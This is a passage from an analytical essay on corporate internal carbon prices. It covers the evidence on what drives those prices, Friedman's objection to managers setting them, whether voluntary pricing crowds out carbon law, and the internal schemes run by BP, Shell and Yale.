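| Internal fee | $21 | $52 |
| Offset price | $15 | $23 |

The median fee is more than a third lower than the median shadow price. One explanation is that managers accept a high price more readily when nobody has to pay it. Another is that firms base shadow prices on the higher charges they expect in the future, whereas a fee applies now. The medians come from different firms, so comparing them can't show which explanation is right.

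If a firm faces no carbon charge today, a price of $49 is hard to explain as a forecast. By the arithmetic above, the firm would have to be sure of an $83 charge from year six, or see a 40% chance that governments will start charging for the full damage. But many firms already pay for their carbon. Net Zero Climate puts the price in the EU's Emissions Trading System at about €70, so a European power company that uses $49 is assuming its carbon costs will fall. The median combines both groups, so it is a poor guide to what either expects.

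### Where the numbers come from

Net Zero Climate lists four things a firm can base its price on: the cost of its own emissions cuts, the price in a government permit market, an estimate of the damage, or what it can afford. Only the permit price is closely related to forecasting law. The damage estimates a firm can choose from range from $51 a tonne, the US government's figure in 2021, to $390.

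Many firms combine these methods. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, charges itself $200 a tonne for direct emissions and purchased energy, $100 for business travel and $10 for other emissions from suppliers and customers (Scope 3). It says the rates differ because it has more control over some sources than others. The $200 rate is close to EPA's damage estimate, but Klarna charges itself a twentieth as much for a supplier's tonne, which does the same harm as its own.

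Using two prices at once can also lead a firm to count the same benefit twice. WBCSD describes a €10m logistics project that avoids 50,000 tonnes of emissions, or €200 a tonne. The firm's limit is €150, so it would reject the project. WBCSD then values each avoided tonne at €100, which reduces the net cost to €100 a tonne, and the project passes. This is correct if the firm will save that €100 on fuel or carbon charges, but if the value is another internal price, the firm has counted the benefit twice, because the €150 limit already includes the value of avoiding a tonne.

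Lyu and colleagues compare four carmakers that reported to CDP in 2021, whose internal carbon prices differ by a factor of more than fifteen. Volkswagen used about $500 a tonne, but only for new passenger cars sold in Europe, because it based the figure on the EU's penalties for carmakers whose fleets emit too much. The penalty is €95 per car for each gram per kilometre over the target. Over 200,000 km, one gram per kilometre adds up to 0.2 tonnes, so the charge is about €475 a tonne. Ford used $32, following the EU permit price for its factories. Nissan based its $194 on the emissions cuts that its investments could achieve. Hyundai's price rises from $30 to $100, based on its forecasts of carbon markets and regulation.

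Volkswagen's carbon price was fifteen times Ford's because the two firms copied different existing EU charges, one on cars and the other on factories. The gap doesn't show that Volkswagen cared more about carbon. Of the four firms, only Hyundai used a method that is strictly a forecast, and none based its price on the damage that a tonne of emissions does.

### Whether prices follow the law

If internal prices reflect expected law, firms in countries that charge for carbon should set higher internal prices. Bento and colleagues tested this with 380 observations of prices that companies disclosed to CDP from 2015 to 2017. Countries with carbon pricing tend to differ from others in other ways, which could make a simple comparison misleading, so the researchers estimated how likely each firm was to be based in such a country, given its revenue, industry and board, and its country's income, institutions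 and attitudes. They then paired each firm in a carbon-pricing country with the most similar firm elsewhere.

Firms in carbon-pricing countries used an average internal price of $48 a tonne, compared with $22 for matched firms elsewhere, a difference of about $27. With sampling error alone, the true effect could be between roughly $5 and $48. The paper reports that the result is significant at the 1% level, but under the usual two-sided test it is significant only at the 5% level.

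The average national carbon price in the sample was only $10.50, so firms seem to have added far more than the law charged them, which is odd if they were simply copying the legal price. Bento and colleagues suggest that these firms expected the charge to rise, or faced other climate rules that also cost money per tonne. But among firms that earned at least 75% of their revenue at home, the effect fell to $16 and was only weakly significant. These firms are the most exposed to their own country's law, so a forecast of that law should affect them most. Perhaps multinationals use the price of the strictest country in which they operate.

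Trinks, Mulder and Scholtens (2022), in *External carbon costs and internal carbon pricing*, measured exposure better by recording whether a firm had operations under a carbon tax or permit scheme anywhere, not just where it had its head office. The two measures were only weakly correlated (0.18). Their sample was also far larger, with 3,725 firms in 36 countries from 2014 to 2017.

Exposure to a carbon charge raised the probability that a firm used an internal price by 10 to 13 percentage points, after allowing for size, emissions, industry and other differences. That is a large effect, since firms used an internal price in only 12% of the yearly observations. Firms were also more likely to have a price where climate policy in general was tighter, by about one percentage point when existing policies implied emissions cuts one percentage point a year faster.

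Governments' promises had no such clear effect. Trinks and colleagues measured the gap between the emissions each country's policies would produce by 2030 and the level it had pledged. A wide gap means the government must pass more laws to meet its pledge, so a forward-looking firm that believed the pledge should prepare for them. In most versions of the analysis, the gap made no significant difference to adoption. Firms appear to respond to existing laws and their direction, and to give little weight to laws that governments have only promised.

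Trinks and colleagues found no significant effect of policy on the level of the price, but with only 359 prices, they can't rule out a moderate one. Their main estimate is compatible with exposed firms setting prices anywhere from about 10% lower to 70% higher, but not with the doubling that Bento and colleagues report. Both studies also rely on companies that chose to publish a price. There is good evidence that carbon laws lead firms to adopt internal prices, but only weak evidence that they determine how high those prices are.

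### What else predicts a price

Lyu and colleagues found that the strongest predictors have little to do with law. Firms with a science-based target, a voluntary goal for cutting emissions in line with climate science, were 14.5 percentage points more likely to use an internal price. Among firms that used a price, those with such a target set it 18.5% higher. An environmental rating ten points higher, on a scale of 100, was associated with a 2.3 percentage point higher chance of using a price. Trinks and colleagues also found that large, visible and well-rated firms adopt internal prices more often, and concluded that pressure from investors and the public matters more than uncertainty about future carbon costs.

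Heavy emitters are more likely to have an internal carbon price, as the forecasting view predicts. The coefficients that Lyu and colleagues report imply that a firm with ten times another's direct emissions is about four percentage points more likely to use one. But heavier emitters don't set higher prices. Board size predicts the price level better than emissions do, and each additional director is associated with a price about 5% lower. Lyu and colleagues guess that this is because small boards are more agile.

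Private standards may come to matter more. Trellis' *Earning Leadership status with SBTi could cost companies billions* reports that the Science Based Targets initiative, which runs the leading scheme for science-based emissions targets, will recognise companies that use an internal carbon price and carbon credits to address their continuing emissions. The top tier of recognition would cost some heavy emitters billions of dollars a year. A firm that sets its price to earn this status is following a rule made by a private body rather than a government.

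### When the law retreats

The strongest evidence for the forecasting view comes from June 2017, when the first Trump administration announced that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement. There was no federal carbon tax before or after, so the announcement changed what firms could expect but not what they paid. Lyu and colleagues matched US firms with similar foreign ones and found that, after the announcement, adoption of internal carbon prices among the US firms fell by 11.8 percentage points relative to the foreign firms. Among firms that reported a price, the price didn't change significantly.

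A firm forecasting future law would do this, but the announcement may also have changed how much a US company benefited from appearing environmentally responsible. A firm that had adopted a price to please the federal government would also have dropped it.

Tighter laws had no comparable effect. In 2019 the United Kingdom legislated for net-zero emissions by 2050 and Canada introduced a federal carbon price for industry. Lyu and colleagues find no significant change in adoption or price levels after either, though the coefficients in their text don't match those in their table. They suggest that firms needed more time. Firms may also have adjusted in anticipation of the laws, and a before-and-after comparison would miss that response.

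The US government has retreated much further since January 2025, and if the 2017 pattern holds, adoption by US firms should fall again. There is no good evidence yet on whether it has. CDP's latest count is for 2024. The consultancy BCG (2025) surveyed 1,924 companies and reports that use of internal carbon pricing is increasing, but its sample is worldwide.

Firms that sell abroad have reasons to keep an internal carbon price whatever the US government does. The World Bank counted seven more carbon taxes and permit schemes in 2026 than a year earlier, and reports that every large middle-income economy now has one or is planning one. The EU began charging for the carbon in some imports in January 2026, and WBCSD expects the UK to follow a year later. A US steelmaker with European customers could therefore stop expecting a US carbon tax and still need an internal price.

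### Firms that expect no charge

About half of the firms with an internal price in Trinks and colleagues' sample had no operations under a carbon tax or permit scheme. Some were presumably preparing for one, but others say they weren't. Spencer Reeder of Audi of America told Trellis that he saw no sign of a coming federal carbon tax, and that the company priced carbon "to take responsibility for our own carbon", though its parent, Volkswagen, does face European charges. In CDP's 2020 survey, 60% of respondents named low-carbon investment as a key reason for having a price, and others mentioned energy efficiency or changing staff behaviour.

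CDP found that 60% of the 1,830 companies that faced or expected a carbon price didn't consider it a substantive risk to their business. CDP regards this as a gap in what companies tell investors, but many of the companies may be right. A software firm that emits 10,000 tonnes a year would pay $500,000 at $50 a tonne, which is trivial for a large company.

The pattern across industries is even harder to reconcile with the idea that firms are forecasting future law. Lyu and colleagues find average prices of $32 to $42 in energy, basic materials, utilities and technology. Health care has the highest average, at $118, though it emits relatively little and faces few carbon charges. Bento and colleagues also found the highest prices in health care in 2016. A few firms may be skewing these averages, but internal fees show a similar pattern. In a survey of more than 220 companies by Carbon Capital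 Lab, a research firm, technology and professional services companies tended to charge the most. Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, charges $134 a tonne on its direct emissions and those from business travel and purchased energy.

Margaret Morales, who founded Carbon Capital Lab, observes that fees are higher in industries that earn more profit per tonne. One of the four methods Net Zero Climate lists, charging what the firm can afford, works this way. Its example prices are 1%, 2% and 3% of profit per tonne, which come to $5 to $15 for a transport company and $210 to $945 for technology and finance companies. Swiss Re's $134 fee would take less than 1% of profit from a typical technology or finance company and about 27% from a transport company.

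Firms with the least carbon to cut tend to set the highest prices, the reverse of what someone trying to reduce the damage would choose. The simple form of the shareholder argument doesn't explain this either, because a tonne does the same harm whoever emits it. Owners willing to give up a small share of profit, but not a large one, would produce this pattern. Heavy emitters, whose prices are closer to actual carbon charges, probably do set them by forecasting future law. Other firms seem to be influenced more by what they can afford and by their reputation.

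### Harms that nobody expects to regulate

A firm that bases its price only on the law it expects has no reason to price a harm that it expects to stay legal and free. In the calculation above, the price is proportional to the chance of a charge, so it is zero when that chance is zero, however large the damage. A 1% chance of a $1,000 charge from year six gives a level price of about $6. Greater damage raises the price only if it makes a law more likely or the charge higher.

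The finding about unkept promises is discouraging for such a harm. If firms give little weight to carbon laws that governments have formally pledged, they will probably give even less to laws that nobody has drafted. By the same logic, where climate policy is erratic and carbon is a low priority, WBCSD advises firms to favour adaptation (protecting their own assets and operations) over cutting emissions. This advice is financially sound, but it doesn't help anyone outside the firm.

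The firm can also influence the law it is forecasting. Bento and colleagues note that companies may use internal prices to signal to governments that further regulation is unnecessary. If this persuades governments, a charge becomes less likely, and a prudent firm should use a lower price.

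## The case for leaving the price to government

If firms use internal prices to hold off a law, that is one reason for governments to set the price instead. Critics of voluntary pricing also object that managers have no mandate to spend other people's money on public purposes, and that cutting emissions will cost more if firms choose their own prices than it would under a single law.

### A tax that nobody voted for

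*A Friedman doctrine* (Friedman, 1970) argues that a manager is an employee of the owners, so one who spends more on reducing pollution than the law requires or the company's interests justify is spending other people's money. The cost may fall on shareholders, customers or workers, but in each case the manager has decided whom to tax, how much to take and what to spend it on. An unelected manager makes these decisions outside the system of legislatures, courts and elections that controls them in government.

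Friedman's objection applies only to an internal price higher than profit can justify. A price that forecasts a carbon tax serves the owners' profits, and so does one that exists only to improve the company's image. Friedman found the second kind distasteful but declined to condemn it, because asking managers to give up profitable window dressing would be asking them to exercise social responsibility. In the earlier example, a manager who changes the shadow price in a spreadsheet from $29 to $49 costs the owners $25m if no government ever charges for the carbon.

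EPA's damage estimate depends heavily on the discount rate, and choosing that rate is partly a judgement about how much harm to people decades from now should count against money today. Even a manager who accepts EPA's central figure of $210 has to decide whether the firm should pay all of it or a tenth. Friedman asked how an executive could know "his appropriate share", and executives don't learn that from making and selling products.

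Putting a price on deaths is harder still. Economists usually start from what people pay for small cuts in their own risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $50 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $5m to prevent one expected death. That $5m is called the value of a statistical life. Poorer people can afford to pay less for the same safety, so a firm that estimated the value separately in each country would treat a death in Bangladesh as a smaller loss than a death in Belgium. A single worldwide figure avoids this, but somebody has to choose it, and it's not obvious why that should be a firm's finance department.

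Under Friedman's own premises, managers have a mandate to set a carbon price if shareholders vote for one, as Hart and Zingales would like. He says that managers should follow the owners' desires, which will "generally" be to make money, and he doesn't object to a sole proprietor who gives up profit for a cause. He answers that activist shareholders are making other shareholders contribute against their will. This seems weak, because outvoted shareholders also pay for mergers they opposed. But shareholders almost never get to vote on an internal carbon price, and most of them vote against much milder environmental proposals, so his objection to managers setting one mostly holds in practice.

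Friedman's argument is less convincing as a defence of charging nothing. In his ideal market, nobody coerces anyone and everyone who takes part has agreed to do so. People downwind of a factory haven't agreed to anything, so they haven't authorised a price of zero either. Friedman accepts that government must sometimes step in, and thinks the manager should follow the existing rules until it does. Some people object that the problem is too urgent to wait for government. He replies that they have failed to persuade their fellow citizens and now want to get their way undemocratically.

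Leaving the price to government is a good answer when the people who suffer the harm can vote on it. Most of the people a tonne of carbon dioxide will hurt live in other countries or haven't been born, so they can't vote in the country that emits it. Since 2025, the United States government has also had no estimate of the damage for a manager to defer to.

### Different prices at different firms

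A single internal price keeps down the cost of cutting emissions across a firm's divisions, but no firm can make other firms use the same price. Internal prices in Bento and colleagues' sample averaged $33, with a standard deviation of $68, so it would not be unusual for one firm to use $10 and another $100.

Suppose two firms, H and L, have the same costs of cutting emissions. The first tonne costs almost nothing to avoid, and the cost of avoiding each further tonne rises by $1 for every thousand tonnes cut. H uses an internal price of $100 a tonne and L uses $10.

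| Internal prices | Cut by H (tonnes) | Cut by L (tonnes) | Total cut (tonnes) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 at H, $10 at L | 100,000 | 10,000 | 110,000 | $5.05m |
| $55 at both | 55,000 | 55,000 | 110,000 | $3.03m |
| $71 at both | 71,000 | 71,000 | 142,000 | $5.04m |

H pays $100 to avoid its last tonne while L turns down cuts that would cost $11. A common price of $55 would avoid the same total tonnage for about $2m less, and a common price of $71 would avoid another 32,000 tonnes for what the two firms already spend. A carbon tax would set the same price for both. H could instead pay L to make the cheap cuts, as offset credits are meant to do, but H would then have to find out whether L would have made them anyway.

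Under a government permit scheme with a fixed total, H's high price may achieve nothing. If H emits 1,000 tonnes less than it otherwise would, it can sell 1,000 permits, and the buyers can emit those tonnes instead. Total emissions fall only if H cancels the permits or the government later issues fewer.

Outside such a scheme, though, unequal prices make cuts more expensive, but the cuts can still be worth making. If each tonne does $210 of damage, the 110,000 tonnes that H and L avoid would have done $23.1m of harm, far more than the $5.05m the firms spend. This assumes that rivals don't take up the activity that H gives up. The $2m the firms waste is a good reason to prefer a uniform tax to voluntary prices, but if the alternative is no price at all, they should keep theirs.

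Governments don't charge a uniform price either. Bento and colleagues collect estimates of the carbon price implicit in energy and climate rules other than carbon taxes and permits. The implicit price in Germany was $118 a tonne in electricity generation and $9 in cement, a wider gap than the one between H and L. The coordination argument supports an ideal carbon tax over internal prices much more clearly than it supports existing laws over them.

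### Whether private action weakens support for law

The objection that internal prices could displace legislation is potentially the most serious, because a law can reduce harm far more than voluntary pricing does. Suppose a carbon tax would cut emissions by 100 million tonnes a year and firms' own prices cut them by one million. If those prices lower the chance of the tax by more than one percentage point, they do more harm than good.

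*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models a firm, a group of activists and a regulator. The firm restrains itself to pre-empt regulation when the regulator is active, but only under pressure from a boycott when there is no regulator. A firm therefore has a motive to pre-empt a law only if some government is ready to pass one. Under the present US administration, a firm's carbon price has little federal climate law to pre-empt, though it might still affect what a later government does.

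The evidence on public opinion is mixed. In 2019, researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Fordham universities published six experiments on support for a carbon tax, set at $40 a tonne in most of them. In the first, participants imagined they were policymakers. Some could only accept or reject the tax. Others could also choose a "nudge", a rule that would put households on a renewable electricity plan unless they opted out. Adding the nudge lowered support for the tax from 70% to 55%, even though participants could choose both.

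In one experiment, where the description of the tax stressed its costs, support fell from 45% to 26%. A nudge about retirement savings didn't change support for the carbon tax, so people weren't simply reluctant to pass two policies at once. The effect also appeared among 641 graduates of a public policy school: 76% of those asked about the tax first backed it, compared with 59% of those asked about the nudge first. Some of the individual drops could have been due to chance, but the pooled result is clear.

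The last experiment is the most useful for a firm that wants to avoid displacing a law. When the researchers asked about the nudge first, support for the tax fell from 70% to 60%, but it was 72% when they also explained how little the nudge would achieve. A company could likewise state how few emissions its internal price affects, though it would rarely want to.

Those experiments concern a government nudge, and later tests of similar ideas have had different results. *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions* (Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues, 2025) reports one experiment in Iran and Australia and a second in Australia alone, with more than 1,200 people in total. In the second, participants rated eight changes that individuals could make, rated eight government policies, or took a science quiz. Rating the individual changes didn't reduce support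 for government action.

Experiments on what companies do are closer to internal pricing. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018), Malhotra, Monin and Tomz tested voters, activists and government officials, and found that fairly modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less keen on strict environmental rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined. In *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (2023), Kim, Macey and Underhill repeated part of this work with members of the US public and found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check that they had taken in the information, support for regulation fell by less than two points out of 100.

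Kim and colleagues also tested real company pledges. Coca-Cola's promises on plastic waste had no significant effect on support for bottle-deposit laws. Walmart's efforts to limit an insecticide that harms bees raised support for regulating it by about three points. Participants who read about Walmart were more likely to think the problem was already being fixed, which was associated with lower support. They also thought Walmart was less likely to oppose the law, which was associated with higher support. The two effects roughly offset each other.

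The most realistic test of whether green investing reduces support for green policy took place about a month before Switzerland's 2023 referendum on a climate law. For *Green investing and political behavior*, Heeb, Kölbel and colleagues recruited 2,051 people. Each participant divided 1,000 Swiss francs between two real funds and could then donate part of the payout to either side's campaign, according to the University of St.Gallen's *Does green investing reduce political support for green policy?* (2026). Labelling one of the funds climate-friendly didn't reduce donations to the campaign for the law. A British version gave a similar result, and the combined data show a small increase in support.

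Nobody in these experiments read about an internal carbon price. Most voters have probably never heard of such prices, so they seem unlikely to change public opinion much. They could still influence officials and activists, who do read corporate climate reports, and the later experiments didn't repeat Malhotra and colleagues' tests on those groups. The displacement effect was largest when every firm in an industry joined a voluntary scheme, which would be easier to arrange in an industry with only a few firms.

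### Claims that nobody can check

If a government holds back because firms say they price carbon, the outcome depends on whether the firms are telling the truth. *Nothing but the Truth?* (de Bettignies, Liu and Robinson, 2020) models firms that can claim to be responsible whether or not they are. A firm may later obtain a measure of its performance, such as its emissions, which it can publish or claim not to have. Outsiders can verify a published figure, but they can't tell whether a firm that publishes none is hiding one.

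Let *q* be the share of firms that really are responsible and γ the chance that a firm obtains a measure. A responsible firm always publishes a good figure, and an irresponsible one never publishes a bad one. If every irresponsible firm claims to be responsible, the chance that a silent firm is telling the truth is

$$p=\frac{q(1-\gamma)}{q(1-\gamma)+(1-q)}$$

With *q* at one half, *p* is 44% when few firms have a measure (γ = 0.2) and 9% when most do (γ = 0.9). Suppose customers would pay $100 for a product from a responsible firm, $70 if the firm admits it isn't responsible, and $60 if they know it is lying. At 44%, a firm that claims to be responsible but discloses no measure can charge about $78, so irresponsible firms earn more by lying. At 9% it can charge only about $64, so some irresponsible firms earn more by admitting they aren't responsible. With these made-up values, about 30%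 of the irresponsible firms still lie, because customers have less reason to suspect a firm that discloses no measure once most irresponsible firms have admitted it.

Outsiders have little way to verify that a firm uses the shadow price it announces. Emissions figures are a weak check, since a growing firm can apply its price faithfully and still emit more. An internal fee is easier to verify because it leaves a record of payments that an auditor could inspect.

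De Bettignies and colleagues find some support for the model in a 2013 UK law that pushed companies to measure their emissions but excused them from reporting where measurement wasn't practical. Companies' environmental claims then grew more slowly in the UK than in 15 other European countries. If that reflects less exaggeration, governments can make voluntary prices more credible by requiring firms to keep records that would expose false claims, without setting the price themselves.

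### Firms that asked for a public price

Some companies with internal carbon prices have lobbied for a public one, which is evidence against the view that they price carbon to avoid regulation. In 2019 Microsoft nearly doubled its internal fee, to $15 a tonne. At the same time, according to Trellis' *Microsoft doubles carbon fee as it doubles down on ambition*, it joined the Climate Leadership Council, which campaigns for a national carbon price. Microsoft may have acted partly out of self-interest, since a national price would have cost a software company little compared with a steelmaker, and it was also promoting its cloud and AI services as tools for cutting customers' emissions. Even so, it is unlikely to have supported a national carbon price if it mainly wanted to prevent one.

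The oil companies on the same council are less reassuring. BP, a founding member, spent about $13m in 2018 to help defeat a ballot measure for a carbon fee in Washington state. It said it supported carbon pricing but objected to the measure's exemptions for other large emitters. In 2021 Greenpeace investigators secretly filmed an ExxonMobil lobbyist calling the company's support for a carbon tax a talking point. ExxonMobil disowned the remark, and the council suspended its membership.

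BP's objection may have been sincere, since exemptions do undermine the case for a uniform price. But almost any carbon law that can pass will contain exemptions, so a company that supports only a law without them can back carbon pricing for decades without paying a carbon price.

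## What happened inside BP, Shell, Yale and Microsoft

Most companies that price carbon internally publish the price but little about its effects. Four organizations have released more. BP and Shell let their business units trade emission allowances around 2000, Yale charged some of its buildings for carbon in a six-month experiment, and Microsoft has charged its departments a carbon fee since 2012.

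In theory, an internal carbon price makes more emissions cuts worth paying for. It can also prompt managers to look for waste, such as heating that runs all night in an empty building. Fixing that saves money even without a carbon price, so the level of the price hardly matters, and a monthly report on energy use might have worked as well. The four schemes provide much stronger evidence that managers found waste than that they paid for cuts they would otherwise have rejected.

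### BP's trades without money

In 1998 BP promised to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 2010 to 10% below their 1990 level of 90.1 million tCO2e. It tested internal emissions trading with 12 business units that year and extended it to the whole company in 2000. Nicholls's *Oil firms learn trading lessons* reports that every unit had to take part, and that head office capped emissions of carbon dioxide and methane and lowered the cap by 2% a year. Head office divided the cap among the units based on their past emissions, though it asked some for deeper cuts than others.

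The Foinaven oil field in the North Sea made the first purchase, 10,000 tons at $17 a ton, according to the journalist Birchard. The price averaged $7.60 a tonne in 2000 and $36 in 2001, and business units traded 7.2 million tonnes. BP had met its target by the end of 2001, nine years early, and it closed the market.

Mark Akhurst, BP's climate change manager, told Nicholls that the company wouldn't have met the target so quickly without trading. Victor and House (2006), in *BP's emissions trading system*, give the price much less credit. They interviewed managers and traders for what they describe as the first independent study of the scheme, and found that no money changed hands when business units traded. They concluded that the scheme mainly made managers aware of emission cuts that saved money.

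BP's units did not pay each other real money for the trades. Akhurst explained that payments between units in different countries could have looked to tax authorities like a way of moving profits, the same problem that distorts transfer prices. BP recorded the trades in shadow accounts instead, but it also put each unit's emissions target on the scorecard that helped determine its manager's pay.

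But a bonus for meeting a target, unlike a price, gives a manager no reason to cut another tonne once the target is met. At a price of $36 a tonne, every further tonne cut is still worth $36. Birchard reports that the price of trades also figured in executives' internal accounts, which may have restored some of that incentive.

Birchard's example of a successful cut fits Victor and House's explanation. Engineers on the trans-Alaska pipeline installed technology that reduced drag, so the oil needed fewer pumping stations. This avoided 236,000 tons of carbon dioxide a year. At the average price in 2000, the spare allowances were worth about $1.8m a year on paper. But closing stations also saved fuel, so the change may have paid for itself without any carbon price.

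The speed of the cuts also suggests that they were cheap. The cap fell by 2% a year, but Victor and House report that emissions fell by more than 10% between 1998 and 2001. If the cap had been hard to meet, emissions would probably have stayed close to it. The $36 price isn't good evidence that the cuts were costly, because Akhurst attributes the jump in 2001 to fears of an allowance shortage that never came. He told Nicholls that units always made only a few bids and offers, and that the trades couldn't be expected to reveal a true price "without real money changing hands".

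Victor and House compare BP's scheme to a permit market with a "safety valve", in which the government sells extra permits once the price reaches a ceiling. Firms never have to pay more than the ceiling price, but total emissions can exceed the cap. BP's managers let the market run until it cost more than the company would tolerate. If that's right, the cap limited BP's emissions only while the company could meet it at low cost.

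By the end of 2001 the easy cuts were running out. Akhurst said that units now needed to make large, long-term investments, and that annual allowances were no basis for those. He thought BP needed a longer-term way of allocating allowances and a futures market, in which units could agree in advance on a price for later years' allowances. BP built neither, and it stopped internal trading at about the time when units would have had to make large investments in response to the price. It joined the UK's new voluntary trading scheme and set a new target of keeping emissions at their 2001 level until 2010. It expected half of the necessary reductions to come from credits for customers who switched to less carbon-intensive products.

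### Shell's volunteers

Shell ran a similar market, the Shell Tradable Emission Permit System, from January 2000 to the end of 2002. Unlike BP, it let its business units choose whether to join, and it set no penalties. The roughly 30 units that joined produced around 30% of the group's emissions, which were 97 million tCO2e in 1998. Shell gave them allowances equal to 98% of their 1998 emissions, and auctioned some.

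Very little money was at stake. Together, the units had to emit about 600,000 tonnes a year less than in 1998 to stay within their allowances. At the usual price of $2 to $4 a tonne, a shortfall of that size was worth at most about $2.3m a year, and only on paper. David Hone, Shell's vice president of climate change, told Nicholls it was essentially "Monopoly money". He said the scheme didn't provide capital for projects, but it did affect which ones came first, and managers learned more about what emissions cuts would cost.

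The low price is a poor guide to the cost of cutting emissions at Shell. As Hone pointed out, the scheme attracted units that could cut emissions cheaply. Units with expensive cuts had good reason to stay out, because they would have had to buy allowances every year. BP's prices were higher partly because its units had to take part.

The market was also tiny. Many of the 30 units traded as a bloc, leaving about seven active traders, who still exchanged around 4.5 million tonnes. Halfway through, some units' emissions rose much more than expected, and the market was too small to supply the allowances they needed. They asked Shell for more and got them. Hone said that this "destabilised the system", because everyone else saw that a unit could get extra allowances by going back to the "government", meaning head office. A unit short of allowances could then argue for more instead of cutting emissions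 or buying from another unit. BP and Shell both relaxed their own rules when the rules became inconvenient, even though neither was using real money.

Hone believed Shell was on track to meet its company-wide target of cutting emissions to 10% below 1990 levels by 2002. The trading scheme can't account for much of that cut, because a 2% reduction at units with 30% of the emissions amounts to 0.6% of the group's total.

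Shell had practical reasons for stopping. Some of its plants were joining national permit schemes, which wouldn't recognise allowances from an internal market. Its plants also typically shut down for major work only once every three years, so managers needed to know their allowances well in advance. Hone thought a useful extension would have had to last at least five years. He and Akhurst thought the experiments were worthwhile, mainly as preparation for government schemes. They may well be right, but a scheme can prepare a firm to pay a carbon price without providing evidence that the price changes anything.

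### Yale's four groups

Yale's experiment is more informative because it included a group of buildings that received information about their emissions but faced no charge. The experiment began with a student campaign to make the university sell its fossil fuel investments. Yale decided against selling in August 2014. On the same day, its president announced a set of climate measures, including a task force led by the economist William Nordhaus to study an internal carbon charge. The task force recommended $40 a tonne, then the US government's estimate of the social cost of carbon. The EPA's later estimate was $210.

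The pilot ran from December 2015 to May 2016 in 20 buildings, and Yale used its 280 other buildings for comparison. Yale measured the emissions from each building's energy use against the average of the three previous financial years. Brown and Phung's *From budgets to boilers* describes four groups of five buildings, all of which received a monthly energy report.

| Group | Charge | What the building got back |
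|---|---|---|
| Information | None, though the report showed what $40 a tonne would have cost | Nothing |
| Target | $40 a tonne | $40 for every tonne allowed by a target 1% below its baseline |
| Redistribution | $40 a tonne | A share of the group's payments, which was larger if it did better than the group's average |
| Investment | Assumed to come back in full | Money for energy projects, equal to 20% of the charge on its baseline emissions |

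The redistribution rules guaranteed that Yale as a whole would neither gain nor lose money, but they were the least popular. Managers disliked competing with buildings of a different age and purpose, and said the competition made them cooperate less. They also couldn't predict their bills, which depended on how the other four buildings performed. The target group avoided that problem, but Yale could lose money if most buildings beat their targets. The investment group simulated the second year of a charge, when Yale would have revenue to return. Its buildings invested less than Yale expected, perhaps because six months was too short.

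The 20 buildings did better than the 280 others. Daniel Esty, one of the researchers, told the Yale Daily News that the results were strong and robust, and that "when people have to pay for a harm, they work to reduce it". That goes too far, since five of the 20 buildings didn't have to pay for anything. One of those five, the Gilder Boathouse, cut its emissions by 20% after its staff started receiving the report.

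Respondents from only two of the five buildings that received information alone reported being more motivated to save energy, and Brown and Phung say that combining information with a financial incentive raised motivation the most. This is the best evidence from Yale that the charge had an effect beyond that of information, but it comes largely from managers' answers in surveys and interviews.

Accounts of the experiment also disagree about how Yale formed the groups. *Lessons from first campus carbon-pricing scheme* (Gillingham, Carattini and Esty, 2017) reported the results in *Nature*. The Electrochemical Society's *To Cut Power Use, Put a Price Tag on Carbon*, a summary of that article from Yale, describes the assignment as random. Brown and Phung, however, write that Yale chose the 20 buildings for their type, budget arrangements, meter quality and emissions, then divided them so that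 each group had one building from each fifth of the emissions range and a mix typical of the campus. Both accounts could be right if Yale chose randomly between similar buildings. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Light & Verity* calls one of the four groups the control, presumably meaning the information group.

Under either account, Yale didn't draw the 20 buildings at random from the whole campus, so their lead over the other 280 isn't the result of a randomised trial. At most, Yale assigned the 20 at random to the four groups. Each group had only five buildings, so the boathouse's 20% cut alone would move its group's simple average by four percentage points.

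### How $40 became $1.62

Yale gave most of the money back, so buildings paid much less than $40 a tonne on net. The Laboratory of Epidemiology and Public Health, in the target group, paid a net $1.62 a tonne. Betts House, an office building in the redistribution group, paid about $2,930 on 73 tonnes and got back $4,363, a net gain of $1,434, or $19.57 a tonne.

Yale's pilot report, which Brown and Phung quote, treats the $19.57 as a "marginal carbon price". That's a mistake, because it is an average. The marginal price is what a building saves by emitting one tonne less, and for the target group that was still $40. If a building has a baseline of *b* tonnes and emits *e*, its net payment is

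$$40\,(e-0.99\,b)$$

Suppose the baseline is 100 tonnes and the building emits 103. It pays $4,120 and gets back $3,960, so its net payment is $160, or about $1.55 a tonne. If it had emitted 102 tonnes, its net payment would have been $120, or $40 less.

But Brown and Phung report that managers paid more attention to the net figures on their monthly reports than to the marginal price, which in many cases reduced the price signal by a factor of ten. If so, Yale often tested a price of a few dollars a tonne instead of the $40 it intended. That would also weaken the comparison with the information group, since a building paying $1.62 a tonne isn't very different from one paying nothing.

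The moving baseline made no difference during the six-month pilot, but it would have weakened the incentive further in a permanent scheme. Yale used a three-year average, and Brown and Phung note that regularly resetting it erases the benefit of earlier cuts. Suppose a building in the target group makes a lasting cut of one tonne a year. It saves $40 in the first year. After that the cut starts to lower the baseline, and with it the rebate, so the building saves only $26.80 in the second year, $13.60 in the third and 40 cents a year from then on. A carbon price like that would give very little help to the investments that matter most for emissions, such as a new heating system that takes ten years to pay for itself.

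Brown and Phung discuss one solution, returning the money in proportion to floor area. A building would then face the full $40 charge on every tonne, and its own cuts wouldn't reduce its rebate. The drawback is political, because laboratories use much more energy per square metre than offices and would lose money every year.

### Who was in charge of the heating

Managers gave many reasons for saving energy, and the charge was only one of them. Some said they wanted to win a rebate. Others said the money made no difference, and that they acted because their department head had picked them for the project and they felt responsible for it. The manager of Betts House, where a jammed thermostat was found and replaced, had served on both the task force that proposed the charge and the committee that ran the pilot. He would probably have looked for savings whatever the charge was.

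Kroon Hall, the home of Yale's environment school, shows how hard it is to tell what caused a cut in emissions. Kroon's emissions were 17% below its baseline during the pilot. A team of students analysed data from about 2,000 sensors and found that the ventilation kept drawing in cold air on winter mornings, so the building took up to five hours to warm up. The team found the fault in February, but the fix had to wait until May, because the building's control system was programmed in German and a consultant had to fly in from Germany. The pilot ended on 31 May, so the repair can't explain much of the 17%. Over the 11 months from July to May, Kroon's emissions were 5% above its baseline.

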